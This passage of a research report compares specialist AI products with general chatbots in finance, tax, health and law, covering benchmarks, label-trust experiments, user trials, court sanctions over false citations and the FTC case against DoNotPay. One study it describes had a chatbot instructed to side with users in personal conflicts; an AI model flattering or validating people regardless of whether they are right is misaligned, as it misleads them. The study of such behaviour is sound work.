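Rogo, which sells AI to banks and investment firms, has also tested general models but not its own product. It had finance professionals write 928 questions with detailed marking schemes, then put them to ten models. The two best, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each earned 58.8% of the marks. Choosing the model by type of work and source would have raised this by 4.5 points, which is some evidence for products that switch between models, as Harvey and Fintool do. The gain could be smaller on new questions if Rogo used the same results to decide which model suited which work.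 Picking the best of the ten answers to each question would have added 13.2 points, but a product would have to know already which answer was best.

### A specialist in first place

*AI in finance* (2026) ranks finished tools rather than bare models. It was published by Opimas, a research and consulting firm that makes none of the tools. Opimas gave several systems the same prompts, on tasks such as competitor analysis and financial modelling. Brightwave, a specialist in financial research, came first and Gemini second. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did worse, and Perplexity came last.

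This is evidence that a specialist product can beat the general chatbots an analyst might otherwise use. It does not show by how much, because Opimas' public summary omits the scores and the number of prompts. Results also varied with the task, the industry and when Opimas asked the question, so another round might have produced a different order, possibly with the second-placed general chatbot first.

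The method also cannot show why Brightwave won. Some differences between the general chatbots had little to do with financial knowledge. For example, Gemini could easily extract several files from Companies House, the UK's company register, while ChatGPT and Claude could not. Every system, including Brightwave, produced hallucinations or inconsistent results. In demonstrations of other specialist products, Opimas saw errors that came from the outside data the products relied on. It also found that these products could not determine which of two conflicting sources was right. Opimas concluded that none of these tools could replace a junior analyst.

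### TurboTax and H&R Block in 2024

Consumers are more likely to encounter a specialist product at tax time. In early 2024, *Washington Post* technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested the AI assistants in TurboTax's and H&R Block's tax software, and two tax professionals helped judge the answers. His article, *TurboTax and H&R Blocks AI chatbots are giving bad tax advice*, reports that TurboTax's Intuit Assist failed more than half of 16 questions and that H&R Block's AI Tax Assist was unhelpful on more than 30%.

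In one question, Fowler asked where a California family's daughter who was going to college in Arizona should file her taxes. According to Thomson Reuters, TurboTax's assistant returned general material about renters' credits, filing extensions and the definition of a full-time student, while H&R Block's returned advice to file in both states. Steinhardt (2024), in *Tech Columnist*, gives the correct answer: she has to file in the other state only if she earned income there.

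TurboTax's assistant tended to fail by giving irrelevant answers, while H&R Block's more often gave answers that were on topic but wrong. H&R Block's assistant failed less often overall, but its errors may be harder for customers to notice. A customer can see that an article about renters' credits does not answer the question, but may well believe a confident instruction to file in two states.

Intuit, which makes TurboTax, told Fowler that its assistant had been drawing first on older self-help technology. After Intuit changed the system to use a more advanced search first, the assistant's failure rate fell to a quarter of the questions. This is rare evidence about a single part of a commercial product, because Intuit described changing where answers came from, not the model. Much of the original failure apparently came from the search. However, Fowler had shared the results with Intuit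 before the retest, so the company could have checked its changes against the same questions. A new set might have shown less improvement.

H&R Block replied that the questions lacked detail. Its experts retried the questions that had been answered wrongly and found that different wording, or asking during the software's guided interview, produced more accurate answers. That may be true, but a customer who does not know the rule will not know which details to include. Both companies also pointed to their guarantees, which cover the accuracy of the finished return and so limit the cost of bad advice, but do not make it less common.

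Fowler did not ask ChatGPT or any other general chatbot the 16 questions. The test therefore shows that the products were unreliable in 2024, but not whether a taxpayer would have done better with a general chatbot.

### Tax questions in 2026

No later test appears to have put the same questions to both tax assistants and general chatbots. The consumer finance site NerdWallet tested only general chatbots for the 2026 tax season. Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes the test, in which three testers each asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity seven questions, for a total of 63 conversations. NerdWallet earns money from advertising partners but says they do not influence its evaluations.

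Three of the questions came from a practice quiz for people who want to represent taxpayers before the IRS, and the chatbots got nearly all of them right. They did worse on open questions about invented people. One chatbot gave a standard deduction that was off by almost $3,000, and another answer said an electric-car tax credit was available when it no longer applied. In several conversations the chatbot told the user to file in the wrong state, a subject on which both tax assistants had also failed two years earlier.

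The chatbots also guessed at facts about the user. They carried details over from earlier conversations, even after being told to forget them, and one confused the state where a student attended college with the state where the student had worked. Tax software has already asked customers where they live and what they earned, so an assistant that can read those answers has less to guess. Woock suggests that people with personal tax questions might try the software's own assistant first, but NerdWallet did not test one.

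Makers of tax software also argue that their assistants are more reliable because they are trained on the latest tax laws, a claim Quartz repeats. Intuit doesn't use generative AI for the calculations, according to AARP. That should prevent arithmetic errors in a return, but answering Fowler's question about the student in Arizona required applying a rule, not doing arithmetic.

An Intuit executive told Money (2026) that the company tested the leading general models extensively before the 2026 tax season and found them not yet reliable enough to prepare taxes. Intuit has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a competing product. Preparing a whole return is also much harder than answering a customer's question, so a general model that can't do it reliably could still answer questions as well as Intuit's assistant does.

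## Experiments on whether a specialist label raises trust

Users of a domain-branded product see its name before they read an answer, unlike the clinicians who rated OpenEvidence and the general models blind. If a name such as "AI nurse" makes people more likely to believe an answer, a specialist product could mislead more people than ChatGPT would with the same mistake.

Researchers test whether a specialist label raises trust by showing people the same advice and attributing it to different sources. Most of these experiments measure how credible people say the advice is (trust), and few measure whether people follow, check or ignore it (reliance).

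There is good reason to expect a specialist label to raise trust. Most patients can't judge a diagnosis themselves, so they look for signs that the adviser is qualified, such as a title or an employer. A specialist name could be one of those signs, even if the software behind it is an ordinary chatbot.

### Specialist televisions and wine advisers

The prediction goes back to experiments on television sets that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass ran at Stanford. According to an archived release from Stanford University News Service, people watched news and entertainment on two identical sets after the researchers told them that one was normally used for news and the other for entertainment. Viewers found the news "newsier" on the news set and the entertainment more entertaining on the other. A review of Reeves and Nass's book *The Media Equation* describes a comparison in which some people watched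 everything on a "news and entertainment television", while others watched each kind of programme on its own labelled set. The people with specialist sets rated the same news segments as more informative and objective.

Reeves and Nass think that people apply social rules to machines, including the rule that someone who does many things is expert in none of them. *Switching channels* (Leshner, Reeves and Nass, 1998) found a similar effect in television viewers, who rated identical news stories higher when they believed the stories came from a specialist news channel.

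Researchers later tested specialist labels in online shopping instead of television. Koh and Sundar (2010), in *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media*, had 140 people shop for wine on a site with an automated adviser. They were testing whether specialist labels trigger an "authority heuristic", a shortcut in which people accept advice because its source seems expert, without examining the advice itself. People with a specialist adviser trusted the adviser, the site and the product descriptions more than those with a generalist one.

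*Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents* (Koh and Sundar, 2010) reports another wine-shopping experiment, which separately presented the adviser, the website and the computer as specialist or generalist. All three affected trust and how long people took to decide. *Exploring the effects of specialist versus generalist embodied virtual agents* reports an experiment with 132 students that also supported the paper's predictions about specialist sales agents.

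These are the clearest positive results for a specialist label, but the experiments were small. The one that varied three labels had 124 participants, or about 62 on each side of any comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, that design needs one of about

2.8 × √(2/62) ≈ 0.5

standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much ratings vary between people. It would usually miss anything much smaller. Buying wine also carries little risk, and the generalist advisers had no reputation of their own, whereas many people already know ChatGPT.

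### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

The most direct test of a specialist AI label comes from health advice. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations between invented patients and a source of advice. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three sources:

- "Nurse Dobson", a registered nurse answering through an online patient portal
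- an "AI nurse", described as a custom-trained system that used medical data to simulate a health professional
- ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system that was not built for clinical use

These descriptions explained how the two AI systems differed, which a product name alone rarely does, so an effect should have been easier to find.

Every participant read three cases. One patient wanted to lower their cholesterol and asked about eating eggs, another had chest discomfort and asked about going to the emergency room, and a third was considering freezing her eggs. In the first two cases, about half the participants saw advice that matched common expectations, such as cutting saturated fat or seeking emergency care. The others saw accurate but counterintuitive advice, which endorsed full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates or recommended treating acid reflux because the circumstances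 made a heart attack unlikely.

The table gives the average ratings. The ratings for credibility and following the advice cover the cholesterol and chest pain cases. Participants rated the source's competence and benevolence after reading all three cases.

| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should follow the advice (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
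| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The AI nurse scored slightly below ChatGPT on all four ratings, though chance could easily explain the differences. For credibility, the difference and its 95% interval are

(3.13 − 3.21) ± 1.96 × √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ −0.08 ± 0.14

The specialist label could therefore have lowered credibility by up to 0.22 points or raised it by up to 0.06. The human nurse scored 0.40 points higher than the AI nurse, so the experiment was easily large enough to detect a benefit of that size from the label.

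The content of the advice mattered about as much as whether a human gave it. Participants rated the credibility of intuitive advice at 3.46 on average and counterintuitive advice at 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points in the cholesterol case and 0.48 in the chest pain case, where a mistake could be fatal. In the egg-freezing case, neutral advice scored 3.42, while advice that favoured starting a family and conceiving naturally scored 3.06.

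The penalty for counterintuitive advice did not differ significantly between the three sources, even though a credential ought to help most when advice sounds wrong and the listener has to decide whether the adviser knows better. A specialist product that gives correct but surprising advice may therefore have to explain it, since its name is unlikely to offset the penalty.

Landrum and colleagues had expected the AI nurse to do better than ChatGPT. They suggest that ChatGPT benefits from being familiar, or that people already think general AI systems know about medicine. They also note that each participant saw only one source and so had nothing to compare it with. In the television experiment, people in the specialist group saw two sets with different labels, which may have drawn their attention to the specialisation. A specialist name might similarly affect which of two products someone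 opens, even if it doesn't affect how they judge an answer afterwards.

### People who are sceptical of doctors

The average result may hide opposite effects in different people. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with four statements, such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". People who agreed more strongly rated the AI nurse as more competent, with a correlation of 0.18. Scepticism had no clear relationship with ratings of ChatGPT's competence (−0.04) or the human nurse's (−0.08). The study's abstract says that sceptics rated the human nurse as less competent, but chance could explain the −0.08 correlation (P = 0.10). The evidence is better that they rated the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13).

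The fitted model shows how these differences could cancel out. It predicts that someone one standard deviation more sceptical than average would rate the AI nurse's competence about 0.17 standard deviations higher than ChatGPT's, while someone one standard deviation less sceptical than average would rate it about 0.25 standard deviations lower.

This could matter for safety, because earlier research links medical scepticism to having no regular doctor and delaying medical visits. The people most impressed by an "AI nurse" may be the least likely to check its advice with a human nurse. But the correlation of 0.18 is weak, accounting for only about 3% of the variation in competence ratings. The analysis was also exploratory, and it looked at how competent the source seemed, not whether the patient should follow the advice.

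### Participants who misremembered the source

Landrum and colleagues ended the survey for anyone who could not identify the source of the advice and deleted their data. This ensured that everyone in the analysis had noticed the label, but it also removed anyone who had read "AI nurse" and remembered a nurse, a mistake that a professional-sounding name might cause. The final groups had 527 people for the AI nurse, 488 for the human nurse and 487 for ChatGPT. There is no sign in these group sizes that people misremembered the AI nurse more often, but we can't tell from them whether the people removed would have trusted it more.

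All the advice was meant to be sound, so the experiment does not show whether a specialist label makes people accept errors. Participants also judged what an invented patient should do, and someone with real chest pain might pay more or less attention to the source. "AI nurse" is also a job title rather than an established brand. A doctor may trust OpenEvidence because colleagues recommend it or because its earlier answers were good, but participants had no such reasons to trust a system they had just heard of.

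### An "expert AI" on public policy

An expert label made no detectable difference to political persuasion either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages*, the AI label described the model as trained in US policy.

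The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The expert AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to +2.0). The label also made no significant difference to participants' ratings of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, so most had not overlooked the label.

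This experiment was about AI labels in general, so it had no group that read the message under a plain "AI" label. If "AI" makes a message less persuasive and "expert" makes it more persuasive, the effects could have cancelled out. The group without a label is also an imperfect baseline, because 39% of them thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. Even so, a description much like one a specialist product would use increased the message's influence by at most about two points compared with no description.

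### Trust in weak medical answers

A specialist label can raise trust less if people already trust AI answers without knowing their source. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in *NEJM AI*. They took 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from the telemedicine site HealthTap and had GPT-3, a much older model than those in current products, answer the same questions. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and that the usual treatment is a drainage tube, while GPT-3 said the surgery might help.

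Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 people rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them:

| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

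People trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, possibly in part because they found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right only about half the time.

The "low accuracy" answers were not necessarily wrong, however, because an answer was put in this group even if three physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate and the fourth said "yes". Some of the trust that Shekar and colleagues describe as misplaced may therefore have gone to answers that were vague or incomplete but not dangerous. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, so their willingness to follow the advice was hypothetical.

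Another 100 people rated the answers after reading that they came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect overall. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the doctor label did not significantly raise trust in the low-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues conclude that a good answer and a trusted source reinforce each other. The result could also be due to chance. Participants gave eight ratings to each of three kinds of answer, and with 24 comparisons, about one would look significant even if the labels had no effect. Only about 33 people saw each label, and none of the labels described a specialist AI.

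Labels may affect professionals too. Physicians who did not know the source rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally, while those who knew it rated the AI's answers as less accurate, weaker and less complete. The two groups contained different physicians, so some of the difference could be due to stricter graders in the group that knew the source.

### Sources, confidence labels and warnings

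Other parts of a product's interface may also affect trust. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sources and confidence labels on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The medical question asked for the usual dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and the incorrect one gave 500 mg.

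Small icons showing the chatbot's sources did not significantly raise trust compared with no icons. The chatbot's stated confidence had a clearer effect. People rated the accuracy of its answers at 3.77 out of 5 when it expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. Whether an answer was correct made almost the same difference, with correct answers rated 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62.

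Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, so people may be warier about health even without a warning. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust. That is reassuring only if users find out about errors, and someone who takes the wrong dose may not find out until after it has harmed them.

Describing the limits of a chatbot's training data may not make people trust it less. In an experiment with 508 people, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues added a disclaimer about uncertain training data to a chatbot that answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or its information, and their existing attitudes mattered more. This fits the AI nurse result, in which a favourable description of the system's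 medical basis did not raise trust.

Other warnings can lower trust without clearly reducing a chatbot's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Trust fell when the banner added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", but people remained about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

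The gap between trust and influence is less certain than the title suggests. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.08. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, but the two changes were similar in size. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their data are consistent with an effect on people's beliefs slightly larger than that. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to treat a fall in stated trust as proof that people will resist bad advice. The AI nurse's ratings likewise do not establish what people would do with its advice.

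### A scientific manner

A product can also sound like a specialist without a specialist name. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) used two versions of a chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. The scientific version called filtered coffee "less atherogenic", while the friendly one said it was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels". In a preliminary test, people chose "health expert" as the best description of the scientific chatbot in 28 of 42 cases, and of the friendly one in 11 of 44.

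In the main experiment, 57 people read one of the conversations, which contained one factual error, and then answered three true-or-false questions. The links beside each reply led to correct information. People agreed with the two chatbots about equally often and rated their competence almost the same, at 11.4 out of 15 for the scientific version and 11.5 for the friendly one. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

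People in the study opened the source pages less often with the scientific chatbot. This would be worrying if it held up, because a professional tone could discourage checking even when it leaves trust unchanged. But the evidence is thin, because two-thirds of participants never clicked a link, while four people opened source pages more than 20 times each and accounted for at least 40% of all visits. The statistical test also made the result look much more certain than it was, because it assumed that the variance in visits was about equal to the average, when it was about 16 times as large. The number of different links people clicked did not depend significantly on the chatbot's manner alone. People with low health literacy checked more with the scientific version, perhaps because they found it harder to understand.

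For some people, general views about chatbots may matter more than a particular chatbot's manner. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's warmth affects whether people check its answers, 19 participants wrote that they trusted chatbots by default and 31 wrote that they distrusted them. Only seven mentioned warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot.

### No label experiments in law or finance

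No published experiment appears to have presented the same legal or financial answer under both a specialist name and a general one. The health results may not carry over to these fields. Lawyers pay for a product partly because of its publisher's reputation, which may influence trust far more than an unfamiliar title such as "AI nurse" does. Lawyers and analysts can also check many answers themselves, so the main danger may be that they trust a familiar name and skip the check.

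Researchers could use material from the Stanford and Yale tests of legal products in an experiment. They could give lawyers an answer that cites a real case for a rule the case does not support, telling half of them that it came from Lexis+ AI and the rest that it came from ChatGPT. They could then measure reliance directly by counting how many lawyers in each group opened the case and how many used the false rule in a memo.

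## What people do with these products in trials and at work

The label experiments mostly measured people's opinions of an answer. Trials in which people use a tool to complete a task give better evidence of what they do with it. Court records and enforcement cases add examples from ordinary work but give little evidence of how common such cases are.

### Law students with Vincent AI and o1-preview

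In October 2024, Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues had 127 students from two American law schools, Minnesota and Michigan, complete six realistic legal assignments. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) describes three conditions: no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, and Vincent AI, a legal product from the publisher vLex. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which plans a response before writing it, and the students used it without a legal database. Vincent searches legal sources, links to them, and supplies ready-made prompts based on the task and the documents a user uploads.

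The students were volunteers from the second year, third year and master's programme, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. The table shows what changed when they used each tool. The hallucination count for students without AI comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime*, a press release that quotes the study.

| Measure | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
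| Gain in quality, four of six assignments | | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, five of six assignments | | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Gain in productivity | | 38–115% | 34–140% |
| Hallucinations in finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Most of the gain in quality came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, which was the only transactional assignment. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with a clear gain only for o1-preview on an assignment about a single supplied complaint.

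The productivity figures are harder to interpret. If productivity means quality per hour, a task done 37% faster and 15% better gives

1.15 / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.83

times as much, a gain of 83% rather than 115%. The researchers may have averaged each student's own score per minute, which would let a few very fast students pull the figure up.

The hallucination counts are small, at 3 with Vincent, 11 with o1-preview and 4 with no AI. If each condition covered the same number of assignments and the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. Vincent and no AI differ by only one error, so LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) is right to describe their rates as roughly the same, and vLex makes too much of the difference when it emphasizes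 "even fewer" hallucinations than students working without AI had.

These were also errors in the work students handed in, after they had a chance to correct it. The difference may lie in the products' answers, if Vincent produced fewer false statements than o1-preview, or in how students used those answers, if Vincent's links helped them catch more of the false statements.

### Why the trial cannot isolate Vincent's additions

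The researchers concluded that retrieval reduces hallucinations. That is plausible, since a student with o1-preview had to find the cases elsewhere or trust the model's memory. But Vincent evidently ran on a different model, because the researchers recommend combining reasoning models with retrieval as a next step. The difference between the two groups therefore has two parts:

Vincent − o1-preview = (Vincent − its base model) + (its base model − o1-preview)

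The trial did not test Vincent's base model alone, so it measured the combined effect of Vincent's additions and the choice of model. Students using Vincent produced three hallucinations, eight fewer than students using o1-preview. If students using Vincent's base model alone would have produced 11, Vincent's additions account for the whole difference. If they would have produced five, the additions account for two of the eight, and the choice of model accounts for the other six.

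The comparison of quality has the same problem. o1-preview's stronger analysis may come from its reasoning, in which case a version of Vincent built on it could have had both advantages. Or Vincent's retrieved passages and ready-made prompts may have led students to give narrower answers. A fourth group using Vincent's base model without these additions would have separated the two explanations. The researchers were sceptical about the prompts in particular, because newer models are better at inferring what a user needs without them.

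Two other results suggest that how a tool presents its output can matter as much as the output itself. In an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting, which sends readers to the original text instead of giving them a substitute for it as a summary does, cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and improved nothing.

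*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a purpose-built tool for reviewing debt cases in which a creditor seeks judgment because the defendant has not responded. The tool combines its output with highlights and citations. In a randomised trial, it made reviewers both faster and more accurate, which the researchers believe may be a first for a legal task. This is better evidence on accuracy than the student trial provides, but it covers only one narrow job and one custom tool. It also does not show that the reviewers needed a specialist product rather than a general model with the same highlights.

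### Members of the public with general chatbots

Unlike law students, who know what facts a legal question needs, patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The largest trial of chatbots for self-diagnosis suggests that this can cancel most of the benefit of a model's medical knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice, such as a web search (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Participants read written medical scenarios from a set of ten, then tried to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do.

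When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in under 35%. On their institute's website, the researchers conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the 60-point gap is far larger than most differences between products and general models in the medical tests.

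Two quite different failures could produce that gap. In the first, users pass on everything the model needs, so that it is right 95% of the time, but they adopt its answer in only 37% of those cases. In the second, users leave out so much that the model is right only 39% of the time, and they adopt its answer in 90% of those cases. Ignoring people who find the condition without help, the result is the same:

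0.95 × 0.37 ≈ 0.39 × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

A specialist product would need different features in each case. If people disregard good answers, a name they trust could make them more willing to listen. If they leave out symptoms, a trusted name would not help, and might do harm by making them accept an answer based on incomplete information. A product would help if it asked for the missing details, as Doctorina does in its consultations, or could read the user's medical records, as ChatGPT Health can.

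The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. Thirty conversations are too few to show how much each problem contributed to the gap.

The trial tested three general models and no medical products, so it doesn't show whether a medical interface would have drawn out more symptoms or whether a medical name would have changed how many people followed the advice. The results also weaken any claim based only on a product's score when researchers type in complete cases. A product that beats its base model by five points on such cases could do much better or worse than that model with real patients, depending on how it conducts the conversation.

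Researchers could give participants the same model in four versions, with or without intake questions and under a medical or a general name. Comparing the versions would separate the effect of the questions from that of the name. The test should include scenarios the model gets wrong, because a name that makes people follow good advice may also make them follow bad advice.

### Lawyers who filed false citations

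Court orders show professionals relying on AI output in work with real consequences. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance dispute in a California federal court, a partner at the law firm Ellis George used three AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief. Two were specialist legal products from Thomson Reuters, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI, and the third was Google's general chatbot Gemini. The partner emailed the outline to lawyers at another firm, K&L Gates, who used it in the brief without checking the citations.

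About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations from real cases were false. Michael Wilner, the retired judge the court had appointed to handle the dispute, could not find two of the authorities, so he emailed the lawyers. They removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen other errors still in it. Wilner wrote that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued) by the authorities that they cited" before finding that they didn't exist. He struck the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

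The record doesn't show that this was a failure of legal AI products. The partner swore that it was unclear whether one of the tools had returned false information or the mistakes came from copying out the research. Even if a tool was at fault, it could have been Gemini rather than a legal product. According to the order, the fault lay in using AI without verification, and no citation is traced to a product.

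The lawyers who relied on the outline did not know that it came from AI, so the case does not show that a specialist name swayed them either. One of the K&L Gates lawyers swore to having had no doubts about the citations because of long experience with the partner and his firm. When a colleague passes on AI output under their own name, people judge it by the colleague's reputation and don't see any warning that the original interface displayed.

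The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is much better evidence about a single product. A court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky was appealing a client's sentence. A staff member uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which the lawyer then worked on for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file they received was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

The brief cited real authorities but attributed to them three quotations that none of them contain. It also misstated two earlier decisions. According to the brief, the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a longer sentence given for the defendant's leadership role, when it had upheld that sentence. The brief also cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded being a supervisor. The lawyer admitted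 that the three quotations came from AI.

The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined and said he was unfamiliar with the program, which his office had acquired in August 2025. The judges warned that lawyers must understand a tool's risks "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited the Stanford and Yale test in support.

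These errors are the kind that Magesh and colleagues found in legal products, where the source is real but does not support the claim. Thomson Reuters now advertises a check for this problem, which tests whether an authority supports an assertion. The lawyer could also have caught all of the errors by opening the cases on Westlaw. Six hours of editing did not help because the work went into improving the draft's argument, which is a separate task from checking its sources.

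### Why court cases cannot give a rate

In *Lacey* and *Farris*, lawyers filed false citations after using specialist products. We can't tell from these cases how often that happens, or whether it happens more often than with ChatGPT, because courts don't record how many filings lawyers prepare with each tool.

Suppose that judges had sanctioned lawyers for 10 briefs written with a legal product and 100 written with a general chatbot. The chatbot looks far more dangerous. But if lawyers had used the product for 20,000 filings and the chatbot for 400,000, the rates would be

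10 / 20,000 = 0.05%  and  100 / 400,000 = 0.025%

so the legal product would be twice as likely to lead to a sanction. With different invented denominators the chatbot would come out worse.

Detection adds another distortion, because judges can spot an invented case more easily than a false description of a real one. If legal products mostly misdescribe real cases, courts will miss a larger share of their failures, and a list of sanctions will make the products look safer than they are. The *Farris* briefs first drew attention because of a file name that most lawyers would have changed.

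Errors that lawyers correct before filing never reach a court either. Those cases matter for assessing reliance, because a product that makes mistakes would cause little harm if its users always checked its output. Sanctions show only the errors, by the tool or its user, that no one caught before filing.

### Checking sources and approving tools

Vendors are well placed to measure how often professionals open the sources a product cites, because their software can record each click on a link. A useful figure would be the share of answers for which a user opened at least one source before copying or exporting the text, reported for specialist and general tools used on similar work. This figure would still miss a lawyer who checks the case in a separate database, and would count one who opens a page without reading it. In the small experiment with the coffee chatbot, two-thirds of participants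 never clicked a link, but the experiment involved no professional work, so it is a poor guide to what a lawyer or doctor does.

The evidence on whether employers approve specialist tools more readily than general ones is almost as thin, and it is inconclusive. Sworn statements in *Lacey* describe practices at two firms. The Ellis George partner had recently learned about CoCounsel at a firm training session. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel and other profession-specific tools unless they had completed training developed for use at the firm, and the two K&L Gates lawyers on the case had no access. The firm's lawyer added that clients increasingly want their counsel to know such tools.

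General models have drawn warnings too. Law360 reports that the London firm Linklaters advised against using OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 for English law advice without human supervision. NYU Langone Health, however, gave its clinicians a private version of GPT, which shows that a hospital may approve a general model if it controls where the data goes. A specialist name is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for approval. Finding out which kind of tool has the advantage would require surveying the same employers about both, and separating accuracy from other reasons for approval such as confidentiality, price and existing contracts.

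The K&L Gates rule also shows the limits of approving tools one by one. The firm's lawyers could not open CoCounsel, but they received work by email that another lawyer had partly prepared with it, and that work went into their brief. Preventing this would also have required a rule about checking citations, whatever their source.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

Buyers who cannot test a product depend on what its maker says, and US authorities have acted against two companies over such claims. The first, DoNotPay, sold consumers a legal subscription service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and advertised "ironclad" demand letters. The company said subscribers, who paid $36 every two months, could use the service to draft contracts, contest parking tickets or sue in small claims court.

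*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleges that the company never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. According to the complaint, employees had not tested the accuracy of the documents and advice that most of those features produced, and the company had hired no lawyers to do so. The service combined a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The FTC alleges that the company had not trained any of this technology on a comprehensive, current body of law.

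According to the complaint, a subscriber who wanted to sue for assault would have received a half-page letter demanding money. The chatbot first asked for a short phrase about the incident. It then invited further questions or concerns but gave the same irrelevant reply to all of them, about updating personal details in the settings menu. The company also claimed that another feature could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC said the feature could not do this.

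DoNotPay's website also quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as calling the product's abilities "astonishingly similar" to those of human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's site that young people write.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. In January 2025, the FTC approved a final order that required the company to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support the claim.

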